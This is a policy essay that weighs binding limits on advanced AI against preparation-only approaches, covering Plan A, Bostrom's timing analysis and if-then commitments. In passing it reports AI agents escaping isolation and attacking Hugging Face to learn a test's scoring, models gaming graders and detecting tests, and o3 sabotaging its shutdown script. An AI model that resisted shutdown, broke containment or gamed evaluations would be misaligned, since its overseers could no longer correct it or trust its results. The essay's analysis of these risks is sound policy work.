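Plan A starts with the two governments jointly controlling the supply of new AI chips and tracing the existing ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, gives the plan's estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go to licensed data centres that inspectors from the other country can monitor. Private companies still train and sell models there, and each government regulates its own companies. But the companies must publish how they train their models and what their research teams are doing. Kokotajlo told Axios that this covers "everything but the model weights" (Axios' *First look*). Publication lets outsiders check for dangerous methods and lets other companies catch up, so no single company gains a decisive lead.

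The governments forbid companies from letting AI rapidly improve itself, and cap how capable any model may be. In the early 2030s they raise the cap together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and put huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment, inside guarded data centres and under constant monitoring. If the work succeeds, as it does around 2040 in the story, people give AI the final say over a few matters such as nuclear launches, and development of superintelligence follows. If it fails, the pause can continue indefinitely.

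The deal would not require the American and Chinese governments to trust each other. Each would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without attacking the owner's home territory, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending permission. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose the computing power they had added since it began.

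Alexander explains why the authors don't want to wait much longer than 2040. Arms control agreements tend to collapse, and he notes that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might eventually succeed, and better chips and methods will make dangerous AI easier to build in secret. Waiting would also delay the use of AI against other dangers, such as pandemics.

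The AI Futures Project puts the chance of anything like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%, and even then Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Those odds are attractive only to someone who thinks the other paths are much worse. The timing has also become a problem. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, well before the president in Plan A takes office. In July, Kokotajlo was already saying that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects American rules to slow both countries because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. As an early step, he suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

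### Would the deal work?

Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, supports a slowdown but thinks Plan A might make a collapse far more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he points out that the deal holds back software while the world's stock of compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase would make AI improve itself about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two tenfold increases, so if the deal collapsed in 2033, AI would improve itself 25 times faster than it would have without a deal, and a year's progress would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the speedup would be about 625 times, and a year's progress would take less than a day.

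Plan A would deter cheating by threatening to destroy a cheat's data centres, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects retaliation, whereas under Plan A a country that punished a cheat would expect to lose its own data centres in return. China would have a further reason to hesitate, since on the plan's figures for 2040 its compute would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth. Davidson would rather stop adding chips at first and let software improve slowly, though he concedes that AI built that way may be harder to supervise. His objection matters little to someone who thinks the default path is 99% likely to kill everyone, but a great deal to someone who puts the risk at 10%.

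Critics also doubt that both governments would sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, questions whether China would want the deal. China is only months behind in AI models and ahead in electricity, batteries and robots, so it may not expect to lose. Someone who helped write the plan replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to agree. That's plausible, but it means that whichever country is ahead will be reluctant to sign.

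According to the same critique, the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, Chinese regulators consider a new training method safe and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other. Radar can show that a missile is in the air, but experts may disagree about whether a line of AI research has become dangerous. The author replied that even this loose arrangement improves on the present and that better suggestions are welcome. But the deal would let each government switch off most of the other's data centres, which neither can do now, so a quarrel under the deal could do more damage than one today.

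Séb Krier, an AI policy specialist who has worked for the British government, objects to giving governments so much access. He points out that states have usually caused worse horrors than companies, and that the plan's monitoring is designed to catch a country breaking the deal, not one abusing its own citizens. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already see into data centres if it wants to, and that the plan would let the public and other countries see as much. Krier's argument is stronger, because a power that officials could use is less dangerous than equipment that is always running. But one of the plan's authors wrote that it would still work if far more of the public's use of AI stayed private.

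Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that some people reject the plan's premises. The journalist Timothy Lee doubts that superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz, who takes the plan seriously without endorsing it, agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose the plan. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, expects people working with AI on alignment to settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He hopes that attempting Plan A would produce enough alarming evidence to make governments choose a shutdown.

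### The evidence of 2026

Supporters of limits say that the events of 2026 have made these dangers less hypothetical. The most striking was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, described it in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, though early accounts, including 80,000 Hours' summary, said they were looking for an answer key.

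The attack is strong evidence that a leading developer could not contain its own agents. It is much weaker evidence that AI seeks power, since these agents were taking a hacking test and seem to have been trying to do well on it. It also supports rules on containment and accident reporting more directly than a cap on training. Commercial competition does not explain every such failure, since Lovely reported in August that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had also lost control of hacking agents.

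On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. These employees know the systems better than almost anyone outside the companies, although we can't tell from "many" what share of the staff agrees. Both companies said they might slow down, which suggests that competition leaves them some choice. Anthropic added that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If so, a law that restricted only public release would leave part of the danger unaddressed.

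Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. According to Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation well. But Christiano's warning is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and someone could share it and still doubt that a particular law would help.

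On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal shows that the leader of a large economy takes loss of control seriously, but not that other governments will agree. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for a law in September. Unless governments write the Compact's principles into law, companies will be able to ignore them without penalty, as they can with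 Trump's accord.

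## The case against binding limits

Opponents of binding limits can accept that inaction is a choice and still argue that it is the better one. Limits also harm people, such as patients who die because a cure comes late. Opponents also draw their own nuclear comparison, with power stations rather than weapons.

### The reactors nobody built

American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and placed no new orders for about 30 years. Plants already under construction kept opening, but utilities burned a lot of coal that reactors might have replaced.

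The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then on leave to work at OpenAI, applied this history to AI in his 2023 blog post *Why Am I Not Terrified of AI?* The activists who fought nuclear power felt certain that they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and weapons. In Aaronson's view, they burdened the industry with bureaucracy and raised its costs, which kept the world burning fossil fuels. He fears that people who want to stop AI could be equally certain and equally wrong.

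Coal kills far more people than nuclear power. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, while nuclear power killed well under one. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that the world's existing reactors had prevented about 1.8 million deaths since 1971. In 2017 Peter Lang estimated that additional reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths, but he assumed that nuclear construction would have kept accelerating for decades. Germany provides firmer evidence because its government closed working reactors. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

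It is less clear that regulation stopped American construction. The physicist Bernard Cohen blamed tightening safety rules, which he thought had quadrupled the cost of a plant even after adjusting for inflation. But utilities had stopped ordering plants before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to under 3%, and borrowing had become expensive. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that more than half of the increase in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" items such as supervising workers. Some of that supervision may have been there to satisfy inspectors, so regulation could still explain part of the increase. France also had safety regulators, but it built more than 50 reactors over the same decades, with a state-owned utility that repeated a few standard designs. Regulation probably made the American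 halt worse, but weak demand and badly managed projects might have caused much of it anyway.

Scott Alexander, who later helped write Plan A, agreed with Aaronson about reactors but not about AI. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), he borrowed the gambling rule that you should never stake everything you have, however good the odds. Someone who stakes everything ten times, with a 90% chance of doubling it each time, has about a 65% chance of ending up with nothing. The world could have survived several more Chernobyls and still gained from burning less coal, but it couldn't recover from a superintelligence that killed everyone. Aaronson's warning against overregulation therefore applies to AI only where mistakes would be survivable, as with medical chatbots, and is a poor argument against a cap on superintelligence.

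### The cost of waiting

If humanity declined Alexander's gamble, the people alive today would still die of something else. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. His argument is harder to dismiss as an enthusiast's because his vulnerable world hypothesis supports the case for limits.

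He counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, he assumes, medicine would stop ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 more years. If launching superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching it gives people more expected years of life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is this high mainly because he assumes 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would fall to 33%.

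A government could also wait while researchers make AI safer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for different starting risks and different rates of progress in safety, if a year of life counts the same whenever it comes:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 6.8 months |
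| 20% | No delay | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The percentages in the top row are proportions of the remaining risk. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year's work would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and roughly four fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal. If the risk starts at 50%, it takes 9.4 years to fall to 19%, during which about a fifth of the people alive at the start would die.

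Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and safety work achieves nothing, people who value every future year equally should launch at once, but people who discount the future by 3% a year should never launch. Bostrom also allows that waiting as long as 50 years might make sense if ageing could be slowed without superintelligence.

Delay would mean lost growth as well as lost lives. Suppose AI would raise economic growth from 2% to 4% a year. A five-year delay would leave the economy about 9% smaller than it would have been, and the gap would remain after growth picked up. But extra income matters less to people as they get richer. Bostrom cites the economist Charles Jones, whose work implies that people should accept far more risk of extinction if AI also lengthens their lives than if it only makes them richer.

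Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause that exempted national security could push AI work into the military, and one that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. Chips and better methods could also accumulate during a pause and cause a dangerous leap when it ended, which is Davidson's worry about Plan A. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build the system and then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully, since safety researchers would learn most from the actual system. He also suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. He is therefore arguing against long or early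 limits more than against all limits. If the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, the late stage at which he thinks a pause could help is close.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects, in *Full speed ahead!*, that Bostrom leaves out everyone who might be born later. Extinction would deprive them of their lives too, whereas a delay would not. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work, which counted future people, could justify very long delays if they made extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. Häggström also thinks that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. This is a guess about public opinion, and the sick and old, who have the least time to wait, might answer differently.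 He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

Someone who cares only about people alive today can still reject an early launch of superintelligence if they doubt that it is needed to stop ageing. If weaker AI could do much of the medical work, as Aguirre believes, a cap on the most dangerous systems would lead to far fewer deaths than Bostrom's figures imply.

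### Helping a rival

In Bostrom's calculations, one decision-maker can set the launch date. In practice, an American limit might mainly change who launches first. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants international rules on AI for two reasons. First, it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies didn't. Second, it is behind in the most capable models and the chips that run them, so it gains whenever everyone else slows down. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of keeping arms control agreements.

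Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to develop advanced AI as fast as possible and to deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea the inputs to it, including chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access, software and trained people. They estimate that such controls would lose half their effect in five to ten years. Their own evidence suggests that people are already getting around the controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of their article containing this evidence and the argument that nobody could verify a treaty. These claims need checking against other sources, though Claude's role doesn't make them wrong.

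Their fear of cheating is an argument against treaties, but it doesn't apply to a law that binds only American companies. Their point about slowing the leader does apply to such a law, though how much China would gain depends on how far its developers rely on American models. They say the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western ones. That partly weakens their point and supports Kokotajlo's expectation that American rules would slow both countries.

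A supporter of limits can also accept everything these opponents of limits say about China and still ask what use a lead is if nobody can control the AI. The opponents cite a 2025 Palisade Research test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even after the researchers had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a sign that AI models are starting to act to protect themselves, yet they still recommend maximum speed. That makes sense for someone who thinks China's possession of advanced AI is the greater danger, but an American lead is little comfort to someone more afraid that neither country could control what it built. Those who think a treaty could work also have to show that inspectors would catch cheating, which depends on what the inspectors could see inside a data centre.

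### AI as industrialisation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more worried about what Washington would do with its power over AI. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published in March 2026, he responds to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Some commentators argued that no government would let a private maker of nuclear weapons dictate terms to the army. Patel replies that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed the whole economy. Industrialisation also made aerial bombing and chemical weapons possible, but free societies restricted particular weapons and uses rather than giving their governments control of every factory. He wants governments to ban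 destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would be crimes even without AI. He also wants laws to stop the government from using AI for mass surveillance and censorship.

Patel fears that officials would abuse any broader power. Terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security" are so vague that a government could use them against a model that criticised its tariffs or refused to help it spy on citizens. The Pentagon had already threatened Anthropic with two laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, one to keep Chinese components out of military equipment and the other to keep factories producing during the Korean War. A law written for AI would be much better suited to such threats.

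This is good evidence that officials will stretch the powers they have, but it doesn't show that all AI laws are equally easy to abuse. Robert Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls the choice between more and less government control of AI absurdly crude, since it also matters how the government gets involved and on what terms. For example, a fixed cap on training compute would give officials no say over a model's opinions, whereas a licence they could refuse on grounds of "national security" would.

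The industrial comparison is less favourable to Patel than it looks. Industrial societies often controlled dangerous things before anyone misused them, although usually after many people had died. After a series of deadly boiler explosions, Congress passed a law in 1852 that required inspectors to test steamboat boilers and license the engineers who ran them. Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 required licences for factories that made explosives. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants.

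Punishing harmful uses also works best when somebody intended the harm. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face in July, so a ban on cyberattacks would have had no criminal user to deter. It could still have made OpenAI liable, but only after the damage. Patel concedes that regulation could help companies that want to be careful but fear losing to rivals, though he says he doesn't know how to design it safely. He attributes his disagreement with people who want more control to different expectations about how many developers there will be. He expects many companies to compete at every level of the industry. He agrees that if one organisation could take over the world with an AI that nobody else could match, it shouldn't be a private company.

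### Concentration and resilience

The law also affects whether many companies compete. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that restricting who may build or obtain powerful AI would make society more fragile. By "normal" they mean that AI belongs with major technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, as the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) puts it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They expect AI to change the economy only as fast as organisations can adapt.

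Narayanan and Kapoor use "nonproliferation" for policies such as licences to build AI, export controls and bans on publishing model weights. They doubt that these would hold for long, because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling. Meanwhile, they argue, a few companies would supply everybody, so one flaw in a popular model could expose every product built on it, just as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have enough access to study the models closely. And if somebody stole the weights, a country that had relied on keeping AI scarce would have no other defence.

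Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. A terrorist who gets help from an AI model still needs materials and equipment to make a biological weapon, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. They can also help hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software. Narayanan and Kapoor support some legal requirements, including accident reporting, transparency and protection for whistleblowers, but they oppose restricting freedom based on controversial predictions. In their view, nobody can give a meaningful probability of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of similar events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

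*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, the paper says, and foreign rivals can match the best models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities scarce would therefore have to keep adding restrictions, first on published weights, then on paid access and perhaps on the movement of researchers. The estimate of months also counts against Dodge and Hochberg's hope of keeping China behind for years. The paper accepts that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and it regards export controls on chips as a modest measure that reasonable people can support.

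Narayanan and Kapoor admit that resilience has a practical weakness. It needs Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate, which they say the federal government does badly. Controlling a few companies is easier. A supporter of limits can argue that even a few months' delay is worth having if hospitals and utilities use it to fix their systems, but the delay achieves little if they don't.

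Resilience also can't help with a disaster from which nobody recovers. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) calls catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the risks it discusses, on the grounds that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. But OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone trusting them with it. Although they caused nothing like a catastrophe, the incident is serious evidence against relying on gradual trust. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, puts more weight on biological weapons, where a single successful attack could kill enormous numbers of people before any defence took effect.

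They have since made more room for such dangers. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July 2026, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a sudden break with the past, such as AI beginning to improve itself. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement among other things. They still expect slow-moving institutions to hold back AI's effects and want resilience to become central. But AI that improves itself inside a company's data centre wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Amodei's account of 2026 suggests that the break Narayanan allows for may already have begun.

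## The case for preparing now and restricting only on evidence

Both sides ask governments to act on an uncertain forecast. People who want limits on AI now expect a disaster without them, while their opponents expect the limits to do more harm than AI will. A government that trusts neither forecast can prepare to intervene quickly but restrict companies only if the evidence justifies it.

### Too early or too late

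Evidence of AI's risks may arrive late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which draws on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report recommends no policy, so it doesn't endorse the middle view. But it finds that models now more often recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

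The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that a sudden leap in AI's abilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. It suggested that early warning systems might ease the dilemma. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned of the same dilemma: governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but they may not get clear evidence until it is too late to use it.

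David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma for technology in general in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are visible, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what exhaust fumes and traffic would do, they had rebuilt their cities around cars.

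Collingridge wanted decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong and to choose options they could easily correct, rather than try harder to predict. AI fits his account only partly. Nobody can recall model weights once a company has published them, but companies replace their leading models every few months, so a rule about new models can take effect much faster than a rule about roads.

### The value of an open choice

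In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be better to keep a choice open. They considered wild land that might be developed irreversibly, such as a valley that a dam would flood. Suppose the dam would bring a net gain of 10 if the valley proves to be ordinary and a net loss of 8 if it proves to be precious, with equal odds. Building now gains 1 on average. If a year's study would settle the question, a planner who waits builds only in the good case and gains 5 on average, minus whatever is lost by going a year without the dam. If that loss is less than 4, waiting has the better average, so even a planner with no aversion to risk would prefer it.

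Supporters of limits can use this argument, since publishing a dangerous model's weights, like flooding the valley, is hard to undo. Opponents can use it too if limits are hard to undo. In 2000, Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analysed environmental policy in which both acting and waiting have irreversible effects. A factory that installs a filter can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if the pollution stays in the air for centuries, nobody can take it back, which is a reason to act early. Neither reason is always stronger, so policymakers have to estimate how large each effect is.

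### When waiting pays

Some illustrative numbers show what the answer depends on. Suppose that advanced AI is dangerous with probability *p* = 0.1, and that if it is, it will cause a loss of *L* = 1,000. A limit costs *c* = 20 and averts a share *e* = 0.5 of the loss. A government that waits will find out whether the danger is real, but with probability *q* it finds out too late for a limit to help. The expected costs are:

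- Never act: *pL* = 100
- Act now: *c* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* = 20 + 50 = 70
- Wait: *p*[*qL* + (1 − *q*)(*c* + (1 − *e*)*L*)] = 52 + 48*q*

The table compares this limit with a more expensive one that works equally well:

| Policy | Limit costs 20 | Limit costs 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 100 | 100 |
| Act now | 70 | 110 |
| Wait, with a 20% chance of being too late | 61.6 | 64.8 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance of being too late | 76 | 78 |

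With the cheaper limit, waiting is better than acting now as long as *q* is below 0.375. Waiting saves 18 on average because the government avoids the limit's cost in the nine cases out of ten where AI is harmless, but it risks losing the limit's protection in the one case where AI is dangerous. With the more expensive limit, acting now is worse than never acting, and waiting is better than both unless it is certain to be too late.

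People who disagree about how likely the danger is should also disagree about whether to wait. If *p* were 0.5, a government should wait for evidence about the cheaper limit only if the chance of being too late was under about 4%. Kokotajlo, who puts the danger at more than 50%, therefore has little reason to wait.

Preparation helps by lowering *q*. If better testing and faster procedures cut it from 0.5 to 0.2, the cost of waiting falls from 76 to 61.6, and waiting becomes better than an immediate limit. The government could spend up to 8.4 on those preparations before waiting cost as much as an immediate limit. Competent inspectors might also make a later limit more effective. If that limit averted 70% of the loss instead of half, waiting would cost only 45.6.

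Nobody knows the real value of *q*, but it should be lower if AI improves gradually enough for people to see a danger coming. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that AI's abilities don't usually jump suddenly when the inputs to AI development increase steadily, though progress as a whole may accelerate. It accepts that early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary or even harmful, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the potential harm is severe.

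### Radical optionality

The most detailed plan for preparing comes from the Institute for Law & AI. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate well if they ever need to. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop "transformative AI" within ten years. They mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
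2. Nobody can say with any confidence what such AI will be able to do, what good and harm it will bring, or how best to govern it.
3. A technology with such important military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until transformative AI exists.

Supporters of this approach use the nuclear comparison against both other camps. Hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to buy nuclear weapons, so some technologies can't be left entirely to the market. But supporters also think governments would probably have been foolish to write detailed rules for nuclear weapons before anyone was developing them. They think transformative AI is at that earlier stage, possible but not yet in existence. Someone who thinks companies are already building it can accept the comparison and conclude that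 the time for rules has come.

Winter and Bullock doubt that governments can predict technology well enough to regulate it in advance. Congress passed a law on home taping of music in 1992, and the personal computer soon made most of the law obsolete. The US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Winter and Bullock also expect AI rules to be hard to change once adopted, and Pindyck gives the same reason for waiting.

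Most of the powers Winter and Bullock propose would help officials see what is happening. Companies would have to publish some safety information and report more sensitive details to the government, and auditors would check that they followed their own safety policies. Winter and Bullock think this would place very little burden on companies. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send the government an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after Trump revoked the order behind it.

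The plan would also protect employees who warn officials about a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. This matters because a company could probably have released a model as good at hacking as Mythos without warning and without breaking any law. Governments would pay for more testing and make it easier to hire experts, perhaps including a reserve corps for emergencies. They would also help companies protect their model weights, since holding back a dangerous model achieves little if a foreign government has already stolen it.

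Winter and Bullock want any rules to be easy to update. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek released a model that matched the best of the time, though the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. Legislators would have had to pass a new law to change the bill's threshold, whereas an agency could have changed it much faster. For similar reasons, Winter and Bullock oppose cancelling state AI laws before Congress has decided what should replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a broad ban on state rules might last for years with nothing in their place.

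The plan is "radical" because of how much they would spend on it. If AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, they argue, governments should pay for nearly anything that could improve the outcome, even if there is a 95% chance of wasting the money. But experts are scarce, and so is time in Congress, which would have to pass much of the plan. These shortages may limit the plan more than money does. Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for resilience face the same shortages.

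Britain's experience shows that governments can prepare in some ways and not others. According to Winter and Bullock, its AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart. But *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a review of the country's readiness by parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps that include the lack of a legal right of access to models, of compulsory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous AI. Britain has some of the world's best government testers, but they depend on companies to give them access to models.

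In an article that July, Bullock (2026) argued that people who want strict limits should still prefer this plan to the present situation. Some evidence suggests that preparation appeals to them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask it to start slowing development straight away. Supporters of strict limits might still worry that politicians who pass a mild law will feel they have done enough.

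### Deciding in advance what would count

A government that prepares still has to decide what evidence would make it act. If-then commitments are meant to settle this before the evidence arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises, or a regulator requires, that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, then certain protections will be in place. If the protections aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model and may have to stop developing it.

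In Karnofsky's example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer of a model with this capability could release it only in ways that reliably kept even determined users from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. If it couldn't do both, it shouldn't even keep the model.

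People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can agree on such a rule, because someone who expects the capability next year gets protection soon, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the rule to require little beyond the tests.

The tests are difficult to design. The ideal experiment would ask amateurs with basic equipment and an AI model to make a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers could instead ask people to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive, so most testers ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much use to a weapon-maker, but doing well doesn't show that it would be. Karnofsky therefore suggests requiring protections when a model seems to be getting close to the dangerous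 capability, without waiting for proof that the model has it.

### What happened when a company tried it

Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and other developers followed. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In a February review of its own policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its commitments pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched on the stronger protections in May 2025. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, agrees in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company wouldn't otherwise have made its models so resistant to this kind of misuse. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort. Both are judging their own work, but it is plausible that many busy departments cooperated because the company had made a public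 promise.

The policy was much less successful at showing whether the danger was real. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. It applied the protections as a precaution, but had little evidence to persuade other companies or governments to do the same. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that a model would clearly cross, early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough to convince the world.

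The same month, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's main reasons included the fear of losing the lead to less careful rivals. The old policy also gave the company an incentive to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive protections or a pause. Williams and Freund, who work on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They would rather a company was honest about its constraints than maintained a promise it wouldn't follow in practice. But they object that Anthropic still largely assesses itself, and that if competition is the problem, the company should push harder for regulation. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks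 that is right. In June it also called for governments to have the authority to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*).

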